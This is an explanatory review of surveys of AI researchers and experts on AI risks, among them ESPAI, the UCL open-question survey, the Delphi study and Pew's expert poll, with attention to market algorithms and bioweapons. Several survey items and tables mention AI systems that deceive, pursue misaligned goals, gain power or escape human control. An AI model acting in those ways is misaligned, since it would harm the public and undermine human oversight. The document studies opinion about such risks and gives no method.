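# Surveys of AI researchers on near-term safety risks, including financial markets and biological weapons

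## What the surveys ask about, and how to read them

Since the mid-2010s, several research groups have asked people who build and study artificial intelligence which of its dangers deserve concern, how likely they are and how soon they might come. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts reported the smaller 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 people, which the team believes is the largest of its kind so far. In late 2025, researchers in Queensland and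 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's.

Much of this work concerns near-term risks, meaning harms that people expect within a stated period. That period was five years in the Delphi study and thirty in the part of ESPAI where respondents said how much concern various scenarios deserved.

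### The risks in question

Computer programs place a large share of the orders on financial markets. Each follows its own rules, such as selling if the price drops by a certain amount or stopping trading when prices swing sharply. Algorithmic interaction occurs when these programs react to one another and produce an outcome that none of them was built to produce. For example, one program's sale may lower the price, which triggers another program's rule for selling and lowers the price further. No program has to malfunction for this to happen. The usual example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. AI adds programs that learn their strategies from data, so even their owners may struggle to predict how they will respond to each other.

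Survey questions rarely isolate this mechanism. None of the eleven scenarios that ESPAI respondents rated in 2023 mentions financial markets. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the Delphi experts did judge AI a severe threat to the financial sector, but that finding is much broader, since such a threat could also come from fraud or cyberattacks.

AI-assisted biological weapon design is the use of AI by people who want to make a harmful biological agent. The worry is that AI could supply knowledge or skill they would otherwise lack. Surveys also tend to group this risk with others. ESPAI respondents rated a scenario in which AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, with engineered viruses as the example. MIT Sloan, describing the Delphi study, lists bioweapon design beside hacking and autonomous weapons as forms of deliberate misuse. A respondent who fears cyberattacks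 and hardly thinks about biology can therefore give the same answer as one who fears an epidemic.

The surveys also ask about more distant and more drastic possibilities. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is ESPAI's term for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition requires only that this be feasible, not that anyone has adopted it, and it excludes tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts about the two stages separately in 2012 and 2013. Their respondents expected the step from HLMI to superintelligence to take less than thirty years. The median estimates in the 2023 ESPAI were compatible with this, giving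 a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. ESPAI's questions combine the two outcomes in one phrase, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the resulting probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents also wrote in other catastrophes. A headline about "the chance that AI kills everyone" therefore overstates the survey's results.

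A risk can also be both near-term and existential. A biological weapon could arrive within five years and, if it were bad enough, threaten the human species. Questions about near-term risks usually differ from questions about existential risks in the time period and severity they specify.

### Who answers

In most of these surveys, an "AI researcher" is someone who has recently published at a leading venue, which in machine learning mainly means a conference. Two of the most prestigious are Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had a paper at one or the other for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). ESPAI drew on the same two conferences until 2023, when it added three more and a journal. AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published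 at these six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%.

Outsiders can check a rule like this, and organisers don't choose the experts themselves. But it includes a student with a single paper and excludes an engineer who builds large systems at a company and publishes nothing. Other teams used different criteria. The Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk from industry, academia, government and the wider community, so its "experts" are a different kind of group from the published researchers who answered ESPAI.

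Published AI researchers know how AI systems learn, where they fail, and how quickly they have improved. Grace and colleagues think this puts their respondents in a good position to make educated guesses, but describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Respondents may also know nothing about finance or biology. Whether a run of automated selling turns into a crisis depends on when exchanges halt trading, how much investors have borrowed and what central banks do next. Whether AI would bring anyone closer to a biological weapon depends on many obstacles unrelated to software, and a specialist in image recognition has no more authority on those than a well-read outsider. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 10.3% of respondents reported having thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

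AI experts have a mixed record of predicting AI progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters underestimated recent progress, and AI experts underestimated it by more. Experts thought AI was years away from writing a good high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months of the survey. These errors are a reason not to rely heavily on the dates they predict. They don't show that either group underestimates the dangers, because faster progress may also bring better defences.

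### Three ways of asking

Suppose a survey team wants to know what AI researchers think about trading programs setting off a market crash. It could use any of these invented questions:

- Which harm from AI in the next ten years worries you most? Please answer in your own words.
- Over the next ten years, how much concern does this scenario deserve: trading programs react to one another and set off a market crash? (None, a little, substantial, extreme.)
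- What is the probability that, within ten years, trading programs reacting to one another will make a major share index lose a fifth of its value in one day?

The team at University College London asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?", so the replies show what came to mind unprompted. If 3% of respondents mention market crashes, the other 97% may still think crashes are likely but worry more about something else, or they may not have thought of markets at all. The team then had to sort thousands of free-text replies into categories. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team tried automated methods before settling on repeated coding by hand. Where the coders draw the line between, say, "misuse" and "weapons" affects how common each worry appears.

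With a rating scale, every respondent considers the scenario, including those who would never have thought of it. But respondents can call every item on the list a substantial concern without having to choose among them. The rating also combines likelihood and severity. Someone who thinks a brief crash is nearly certain may tick "substantial", as may someone who thinks a ruinous crash is improbable. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings cannot separate the two judgements.

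A probability question does separate them, and in principle anyone can later check the answers against events. That check only works if the question describes the event precisely, which is why my invented example needs a share index, a size of fall and a deadline.

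## When researchers name the risks themselves

In a poll published in 2016, the research company TechEmergence (now Emerj) asked 33 AI researchers, all but one with a PhD, to name the main risk from AI over the next 20 years and over the next 100. For the next 20 years, twelve (36%) named automation and its economic effects, according to Emerj's *Risks of AI*. Five (15%) named general mismanagement of AI, and four (12%) named autonomous weapons. Six (18%) named no risk or saw no real one in that period.

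In *TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks* (2016), Faggella reported that mismanagement was the most common answer for the next 100 years, with nine responses (27%), followed by automation and the economy with seven (21%). The top answer was different for the shorter period, but the change reflects the answers of just four or five people.

It's also unclear what TechEmergence asked. Emerj says the question was about the "most pressing" risks, while Faggella says it was about the "most likely" one. A researcher could easily think job losses are the most likely harm but autonomous weapons are more pressing.

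Two respondents brought up finance unprompted. András Kornai answered "Financial algorithms" and called them "already super-intelligences without human-centric goals". Daniel Berleant feared a "catastrophic distortion of the economy" by AI that its owners had designed to make money. Both objected to the purpose of these programs, and neither described interactions between algorithms. The answers show that some researchers were thinking about finance by 2016, but the poll was too small to show how many.

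Emerj warns that it made the categories after the answers came in and that other categories were possible. Berleant's answer could go under "the economy" or a separate heading for finance. Joscha Bach's answer covered dependence on wages, pollution and the need for regulation, which could fit three headings. With 33 respondents, moving one answer changes a category's share by three percentage points. Outsiders can't re-sort the answers, because only Emerj's research members have had access to the data since November 2018.

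### The University College London survey

The University College London team asked a far larger group an open question between 20 June and 22 July 2024. O’Donovan and colleagues had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted since January 2020 in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They then emailed a random 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. This method reaches company researchers who post papers without going through a journal, but it also includes people from other sciences who merely used AI in their work.

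O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were about 4% of those invited. Of these, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, 71% had PhDs and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), though the survey was only in English. The team assumes that people interested in the survey's questions were more likely to reply.

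The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. The question didn't specify a time period, so a respondent who wrote "massive unemployment" might have been thinking of 2027 or 2060. The team's description of most of the worries as near- or medium-term is therefore its own interpretation.

No single worry dominated:

- Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, came first at 10.6%.
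- Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, followed at 9.9%.
- Misinformation had 8.8%.
- The impact on jobs had 7.1%.

The public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%) and hype (5.1%) came next. Existential risk ranked sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them, although another 542 people in the final sample left the question blank.

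The risks that respondents named varied by group. Women mentioned bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%), and researchers at companies were more likely than others to mention hype and jobs. The widest gap was between respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, about half of the total, and those who thought it was not. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or about keeping AI aligned with human aims, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

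*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, compared researchers with the public by reusing questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK population. Researchers were much more positive overall. Among them, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks, against 57% of the public, and 9% thought the risks were greater, against 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers saw no way that AI could improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Even so, the researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

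The two groups agreed more about harms. Given a list of possible negative effects, both most often chose disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers' fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service. The team had expected the two groups to differ markedly and was surprised by how much they agreed about harms.

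That agreement concerns a list that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't show what the public would have named unprompted. The comparison is also between researchers worldwide and the public in one country, although the team found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out that the survey also predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

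### How sorting changes the ranking

One researcher read a tenth of the 3,718 free-text answers and drew up 65 categories. The team discussed and refined these, then sorted all the answers into 51 categories. Although the question asked for "one thing", an answer could go into up to three categories, so the published percentages add up to about 137%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in her article for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

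The top two categories, misuse and malicious use, were especially hard to separate. The team's example of "misuse" is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds a lot like malicious use. Karanam writes that few respondents who worried about misuse described a specific case, so readers often can't tell whether they had criminals or careless office workers in mind. Combining the two categories would have put up to 20.5% of answers in one group and made it harder to claim that "no single worry dominated".

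Other mergers would be just as defensible. The groupings below are illustrations and do not come from O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Merged group | Published categories it combines | Combined share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and unreliable content | Misinformation (8.8%), manipulation (1.9%), low-quality mass content (1.1%), fraud (0.9%), inability to tell AI from human work (0.7%) | 13.4% |
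| Corporate power and inequality | Power concentration (3.9%), inequality (3.8%), development for profit (3.2%), technology companies (2.1%) | 13.0% |
| Advanced AI beyond human control | Alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%), advanced AI (2.0%), disempowerment (1.0%) | 10.4% |

These totals are upper limits, since an answer in two categories counts twice, but the true totals may not be much lower. The team's four categories about how people use AI add up to 26.8%, and the team found that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them.

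Each merged group would rank above or close to malicious use, which ranks first in the published table. The third group is the most contentious, because the 3% figure for existential risk has become the survey's best-known result. Someone who worries that AI will make high-stakes decisions without sharing human interests may or may not be thinking of human extinction. Karanam notes that more people worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI than named existential risk. A sceptic could cite 3% and a worried reader 10% from the same answers, depending on how they are grouped.

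Sorting answers into categories can also hide how often a risk was named. Autonomous weapons made up 12% of the answers in the TechEmergence poll, but the London table has no category for weapons. The team's example of malicious use includes "armed forces" in a list of worrying users, so at least one answer of this sort was counted there. The table has no category for financial markets either. An answer about engineered viruses would probably have been counted under malicious use, and one about trading programs might be under "specific applications" (0.7%). The published percentages therefore can't show how many people named biological weapons or financial markets.

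### What respondents leave unsaid

Respondents to the London survey both answered an open question about their main worry and ticked harms on a list. In the open question, 8.8% named misinformation, while Tech Brew reports that 77% ticked it on the list. Much of the difference comes from the task, since respondents could tick as many harms as they liked but had to name one main worry. Still, a reader who saw only the open answers could easily conclude that nine in ten AI researchers weren't worried about misinformation. Similarly, 3.8% named inequality, but a large majority agreed, when asked, that they worried about AI harming some people more than others.

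Experiments outside AI separate the effect of the question format from the effect of the task. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some voters saw five options and others answered in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% chose the economy when it was on the list, but only 35% named it without the list. Of the open answers, 43% named something outside the five options, compared with 8% of the closed ones. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes an earlier experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked people what they most wanted in a job. Nearly 60% of the open answers didn't fit the options in the closed version.

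The main argument for open questions is that whoever writes a list of risks has to guess beforehand what might worry people. A survey team interested in dangerous AI systems might not think to include hype or the public's misunderstanding of AI, but each of those drew more answers in the London survey than existential risk did.

The first thing that comes to mind may not be what matters most to a person. It might just be something from that morning's news. Geer (1991) tested this with an experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* and found that, on balance, open answers do reflect people's important concerns. But Pew Research Center warns that people are much more likely to mention a topic in an open answer if an earlier closed question has raised it. The London questionnaire had its list of harms and its open question in the same block. If the list came first, some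 of those who wrote "misinformation" may have been repeating what they had just read.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term dangers. The figure is good evidence that few AI researchers consider existential risk their biggest worry, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it. A person can put the chance of human extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 ESPAI according to AI Impacts, and still worry most about jobs.

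### Interviews about automated AI research

Interviewers can ask respondents to clarify their answers, which is not possible when coding written responses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had done so previously. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

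Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most said it would make other dangers worse. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better AI systems, which can do that work better still. Any harm that depends on more capable AI would then arrive sooner. This idea came up in 18 interviews, and participants in 17 interviews feared that regulators and institutions would be unable to keep up.

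The 80% figure is closer to a rating of one named risk than to a result from an open question about all AI risks. The interviewer had already spent much of the conversation on how AI might speed up AI research when he asked what risks this would bring and how worried the interviewees were about them "compared to other AI risks". This makes the figure hard to compare with the London results, where the 51 categories don't include automated AI research. The closest is perhaps "speed", with 1.6%.

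The choice of interviewees also matters. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through relevant conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. They tried to include people who disagreed. Two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself, and 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. The academics were generally more sceptical than the company researchers. But even the sceptics had mostly published or worked on related topics, so they were far more likely than a typical AI researcher to have a view. The interviews also took place a year after the London survey, in a field that changes quickly.

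Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, used a less leading invitation for a separate set of interviews. It asked for researchers' views on the largest benefits and risks of AI and did not mention AI safety. That reduces the chance of attracting only people who already worry about safety, but the participants were still self-selected. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors accepted, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the payment.

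In the 2025 study, the first author alone developed the categories for coding the interviews, so nobody could measure how often a second reader would have agreed. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each transcript for the charts that sort participants by their position, including how they ranked the risk of automated AI research. The paper's summary lists power concentration among the concerns that participants raised most often, but the detailed results count it in only six interviews, compared with 18 for making other dangers worse. The summary may use a broader definition that also counts secret progress inside a company as a concentration of power.

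## When researchers rate a list of risks

A fixed list of risks avoids the sorting problem that the London team faced. Instead, whoever writes the list decides, before anyone answers, which risks to include, how drastic to make each one and how many years to allow for it.

The best-known list of this kind is in the 2023 round of ESPAI. Researchers rated it in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so the ratings reflect what the field thought then.

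### How ESPAI works

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every round of the survey. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports how 355 machine learning researchers in the first round answered a question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be for humanity. Nearly four times as many researchers did not answer. In 2022, the team invited only a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, because another survey was using the other half, and 738 people took part. The 2023 round included more venues and drew nearly four times as many participants. Researchers from the added venues held much the same opinions as the rest.

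In its invitations, the team described the survey as being about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people wouldn't decide whether to take part based on how worried they were. In 2023 the team also tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team then offered the payment to everyone.

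To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random subset of respondents. That is why only 1,345 of the 2,778 respondents rated the list of risks. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

The team asked test respondents to think aloud while they answered, to find out whether they understood the questions as intended. It also kept most of the wording the same from round to round to measure changes in opinion. But the list of risks was new in 2023, so there are no comparable ratings from 2016 or 2022. AI Impacts still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but has since published them.

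### Eleven scenarios over thirty years

The 2023 question asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Respondents could choose no concern, a little, substantial or extreme, or say that they didn't understand the scenario. Between 2 and 22 people said they didn't understand each scenario, and the team left those answers out.

Grace and colleagues give exact figures for six of the scenarios in their text. The other five appear only in a bar chart, with a statement that every scenario exceeded 30%. The table below follows the chart's order, starting with the scenario that the most people called an extreme concern.

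| Order by "extreme" answers | Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easy to spread | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers control their populations with AI | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting some people far more than others | 71% |
| 5 | Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
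| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | Over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Over 30% |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI and less with each other | Over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals gain great power and reduce the role of humans in decisions | Over 30% |
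| 11 | Near-full automation of labour makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | Over 30% |

At least one of the five scenarios without an exact figure also worried a majority of the researchers. The number of scenarios above 50% was six according to the summary of an early version of the paper, and seven according to a caption in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

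The scenario that mentions engineered viruses ties for third by the share of respondents who considered it at least a substantial concern, but ranks fifth by the share who considered it an extreme one. Compared with inequality, it was at least a substantial concern for more respondents but an extreme concern for fewer. Respondents may have thought an attack would be terrible but unlikely, or they may have had milder "powerful tools" in mind than a virus.

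Financial markets were not on the list. Respondents could add them under "other", but only 115 added anything, about 9% of those who saw the list. In the election experiment, a similar share of American voters, 8%, gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Because most people stick to the options they are given, the absence of trading algorithms from the ESPAI results is not evidence that AI researchers consider them safe.

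Tech Brew reports that 65% of researchers ticked the use of personal data without consent on the London team's list of harms, and 59% ticked cybercrime. ESPAI also has no separate item for either, although a respondent could have thought of hacking as one of the "powerful tools". It does have separate items for false information, manipulated opinion, two consequences of near-full automation and two versions of AI with the wrong goals. A different team could have written an equally reasonable list with privacy, hacking and market crashes near the top.

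False information's lead is less likely to come from the choice of items, because it also came first on the London list, which had different items and respondents from a wider range of fields. Grace and colleagues also cite two public polls from 2023 in which 80% or more of Americans were concerned about it.

### What a rating of "substantial" can mean

Adding up the figures in the table shows that respondents, on average, thought nearly six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. With so many rated in the top half of the scale, it is hard to tell which risk a researcher would tackle first.

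Economic powerlessness scored fairly low on this list, at 47%, even though it would be a drastic change for most of the world's population. Ratings mix likelihood with severity, and the low score probably reflects timing. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, more than sixty years after the end of the thirty-year period. Near-full automation would come sooner, but many respondents may still have thought it too distant to worry about.

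Milder versions of the same risk drew higher percentages in some public polls. Grace and colleagues compare their 47% with a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 68% of American voters were concerned about mass unemployment, and a YouGov poll in which 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs. In a Gallup poll, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that people consider the more extreme scenarios less likely. That can't fully explain the differences, because "mass unemployment" sounds worse than "replacement of jobs" but drew a higher percentage. The polls also surveyed different groups and used different scales.

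The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that the respondents' worries were "in all the wrong places". More than a third of them gave AI at least a 10% chance of leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Anyone who believes that should be extremely concerned about it, thezvi argued, yet deepfakes topped the list. Respondents may have been expressing concern for social reasons, or they may have been thinking of today's AI when they rated the list and of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when they gave probabilities.

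The second explanation is plausible, but it means that respondents overlooked the period in the question. The thirty years from October 2023 end in 2053, and the same survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047. By the respondents' own estimates, machines might well surpass humans at every task within the period the list covered.

The results don't necessarily contradict each other, though. Human extinction wasn't on the list, and the closest item, a catastrophe caused by badly set goals, came seventh. Some respondents could rate both that item and deepfakes an extreme concern, and deepfakes would still rank higher overall because people who dismiss catastrophes worry about deepfakes too. Showing that individuals contradicted themselves would require comparing each person's ratings with the same person's probabilities. AI Impacts has published the anonymised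 answers, so outsiders can attempt this comparison.

Another part of the 2023 survey asked only about likelihood, and over a much shorter period. AI Impacts asked 912 respondents whether users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. According to Grace and colleagues, 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, 20% gave it roughly even odds and 20% thought it likely or very likely. Being unable to know these reasons could make many harms worse, though it isn't a harm in itself. The answers are still much easier to interpret than concern ratings, and they apply to a specific year.

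AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how far people's worries about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", slightly fewer than in 2022. This fits the worry in the London survey about the public's poor understanding of AI. Many researchers apparently think both that AI deserves serious concern and that most of the concern they hear is misinformed.

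### Support for safety research

ESPAI respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 answered the same question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it did at the time. The share who wanted it prioritised more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

The first rise is far too large to be chance, even though only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The second could easily be chance. Most of the change in opinion therefore came before ChatGPT, although the six-year gap between the first two rounds makes it impossible to say when. Respondents compare how much safety research they want with how much society does "currently", so if safety research grew between rounds, the same answer in a later round meant they wanted a larger total amount.

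In the latest of these results, from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 34% of 1,329 respondents wanted society to prioritise safety research "much more", 36% wanted "more", 22% wanted no change and 8% wanted less. AI Impacts' summary says the share who answered "much more" had more than doubled since 2016.

Agreement was this broad partly because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as work whose main aim is to reduce the potential risks of AI rather than improve its capabilities. Its examples included both making algorithms easier for humans to understand and studying long-term existential risks. Someone worried about faulty medical software and someone worried about extinction could both ask for more of it. To test whether the examples affected answers, the team added one about bias in AI for half of the 2023 respondents and found no measurable difference.

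Support was much weaker for a specific problem. Respondents read computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the argument that a highly advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four percent thought this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But when AI Impacts asked about the value of working on it today, 31% thought it more valuable than work on other AI problems, 30% thought it less valuable, and the rest saw no difference.

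Respondents who wanted more safety research did not necessarily want AI to slow down. When asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. A researcher can see risks in AI and still want its benefits soon.

*Expert Survey* (2025) scored areas of research into AI reliability and security on importance and tractability, meaning how easily researchers could make progress. The team multiplied the two scores to measure how promising each area was, with a maximum of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities.

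Research on how AI systems interact with one another also scored consistently well, which the survey team took as a sign of growing concern. This area is closer to algorithmic interaction than anything on the ESPAI list. But its score isn't a rating of the risk, because an area can score well when progress looks easy. The area also covers much more than trading programs.

### Two narrower surveys, from 2019 and 2022

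Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Much of the survey was about conduct and trust, including which military projects AI researchers should refuse to work on. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, such as logistics software. A strong majority also wanted safety research to have higher priority, which is consistent with the earlier and later ESPAI results.

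A researcher may oppose building a weapon because they object on principle to machines that kill, even if they don't expect it to cause harm soon. The survey is therefore better evidence about what researchers thought their profession should do than about which near-term risks they expected.

Zhang and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent in that survey gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, a 2% chance. The median was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

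The 2022 survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, polled researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the processing of human language by computers. Of the 6,323 people in its target group, 327 took part. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed, and 64% disagreed, that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

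This is a striking result for a group that mostly works on language, but the wording of the statement limits what it shows. "Plausible" sets no minimum probability, so one person might agree while putting the chance at 1 in 1,000, and another might disagree while putting it at 1 in 20. "This century" allowed 78 years, far longer than "near-term" usually means. The statement was also about decisions made by AI systems, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could reasonably disagree, since the terrorists would have made the decision. A chain reaction among automated systems would count, but only if it were as destructive as a nuclear war, which rules out almost any market crash.

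Press coverage made the survey sound more authoritative than it was. Fortune (2023), apparently describing the same survey, wrote that 58% of "the Stanford researchers surveyed" considered artificial general intelligence an important concern. The respondents came from across an academic field, not just one university.

### AI experts and the American public

Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States and 5,410 American adults about AI. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at AI conferences. The public sample came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weighted it to match the adult population by age, gender, education and other characteristics. Pew could not weight the expert sample this way because no census of AI experts exists.

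The widest gap was over jobs. According to Market.biz, 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. For weaker connections between people, the figures were 57% and 37%. The two groups were closer on impersonation, the handling of personal information and biased decisions, which worried many people in both. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

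The experts' 25% on job losses isn't directly comparable to the 47% of ESPAI respondents who were concerned about economic powerlessness, and not only because the harms differ in severity. Pew asked people how concerned they were, while AI Impacts asked how much concern a scenario deserved. A researcher who isn't personally worried about unemployment may still think governments should take it seriously. ESPAI also covered researchers worldwide, and its scale had only four steps, with nothing between "a little" and "substantial".

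In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, the third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than the rest. The gap over jobs also fits the idea that people worry less about AI as they get to know it better. But Grace and colleagues found that their respondents, who knew AI far better than either group of voters, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. Familiarity with AI may ease fears about employment without doing much to ease fears about false information.

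## When experts put probabilities on near-term catastrophes

Two recent projects asked AI experts how likely harms of a given size are by a given date, sometimes only a few years away. One is the Delphi study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The other is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Their probabilities for catastrophe differ widely, largely because the two projects define catastrophe differently.

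### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks and posted a public self-nomination form. It could track only the first two routes, through which 163 of 826 invited people (20%) completed the survey. The other hundred or so apparently came through the networks and the form, so nobody can calculate an overall response rate.

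MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* required participants to have two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Participants included professors, government policymakers, risk specialists from financial firms, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company.

The 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

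For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Unlike the ESPAI ratings, this format separates likelihood from severity.

The experts estimated probabilities under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as now and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

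Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
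| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the table means little because the severity scores differ by at most 0.05. Average severity also counts lesser harms, so it can rank risks differently from the chance of catastrophe. For example, experts gave AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than for false information, but it was not among the top five risks by average severity.

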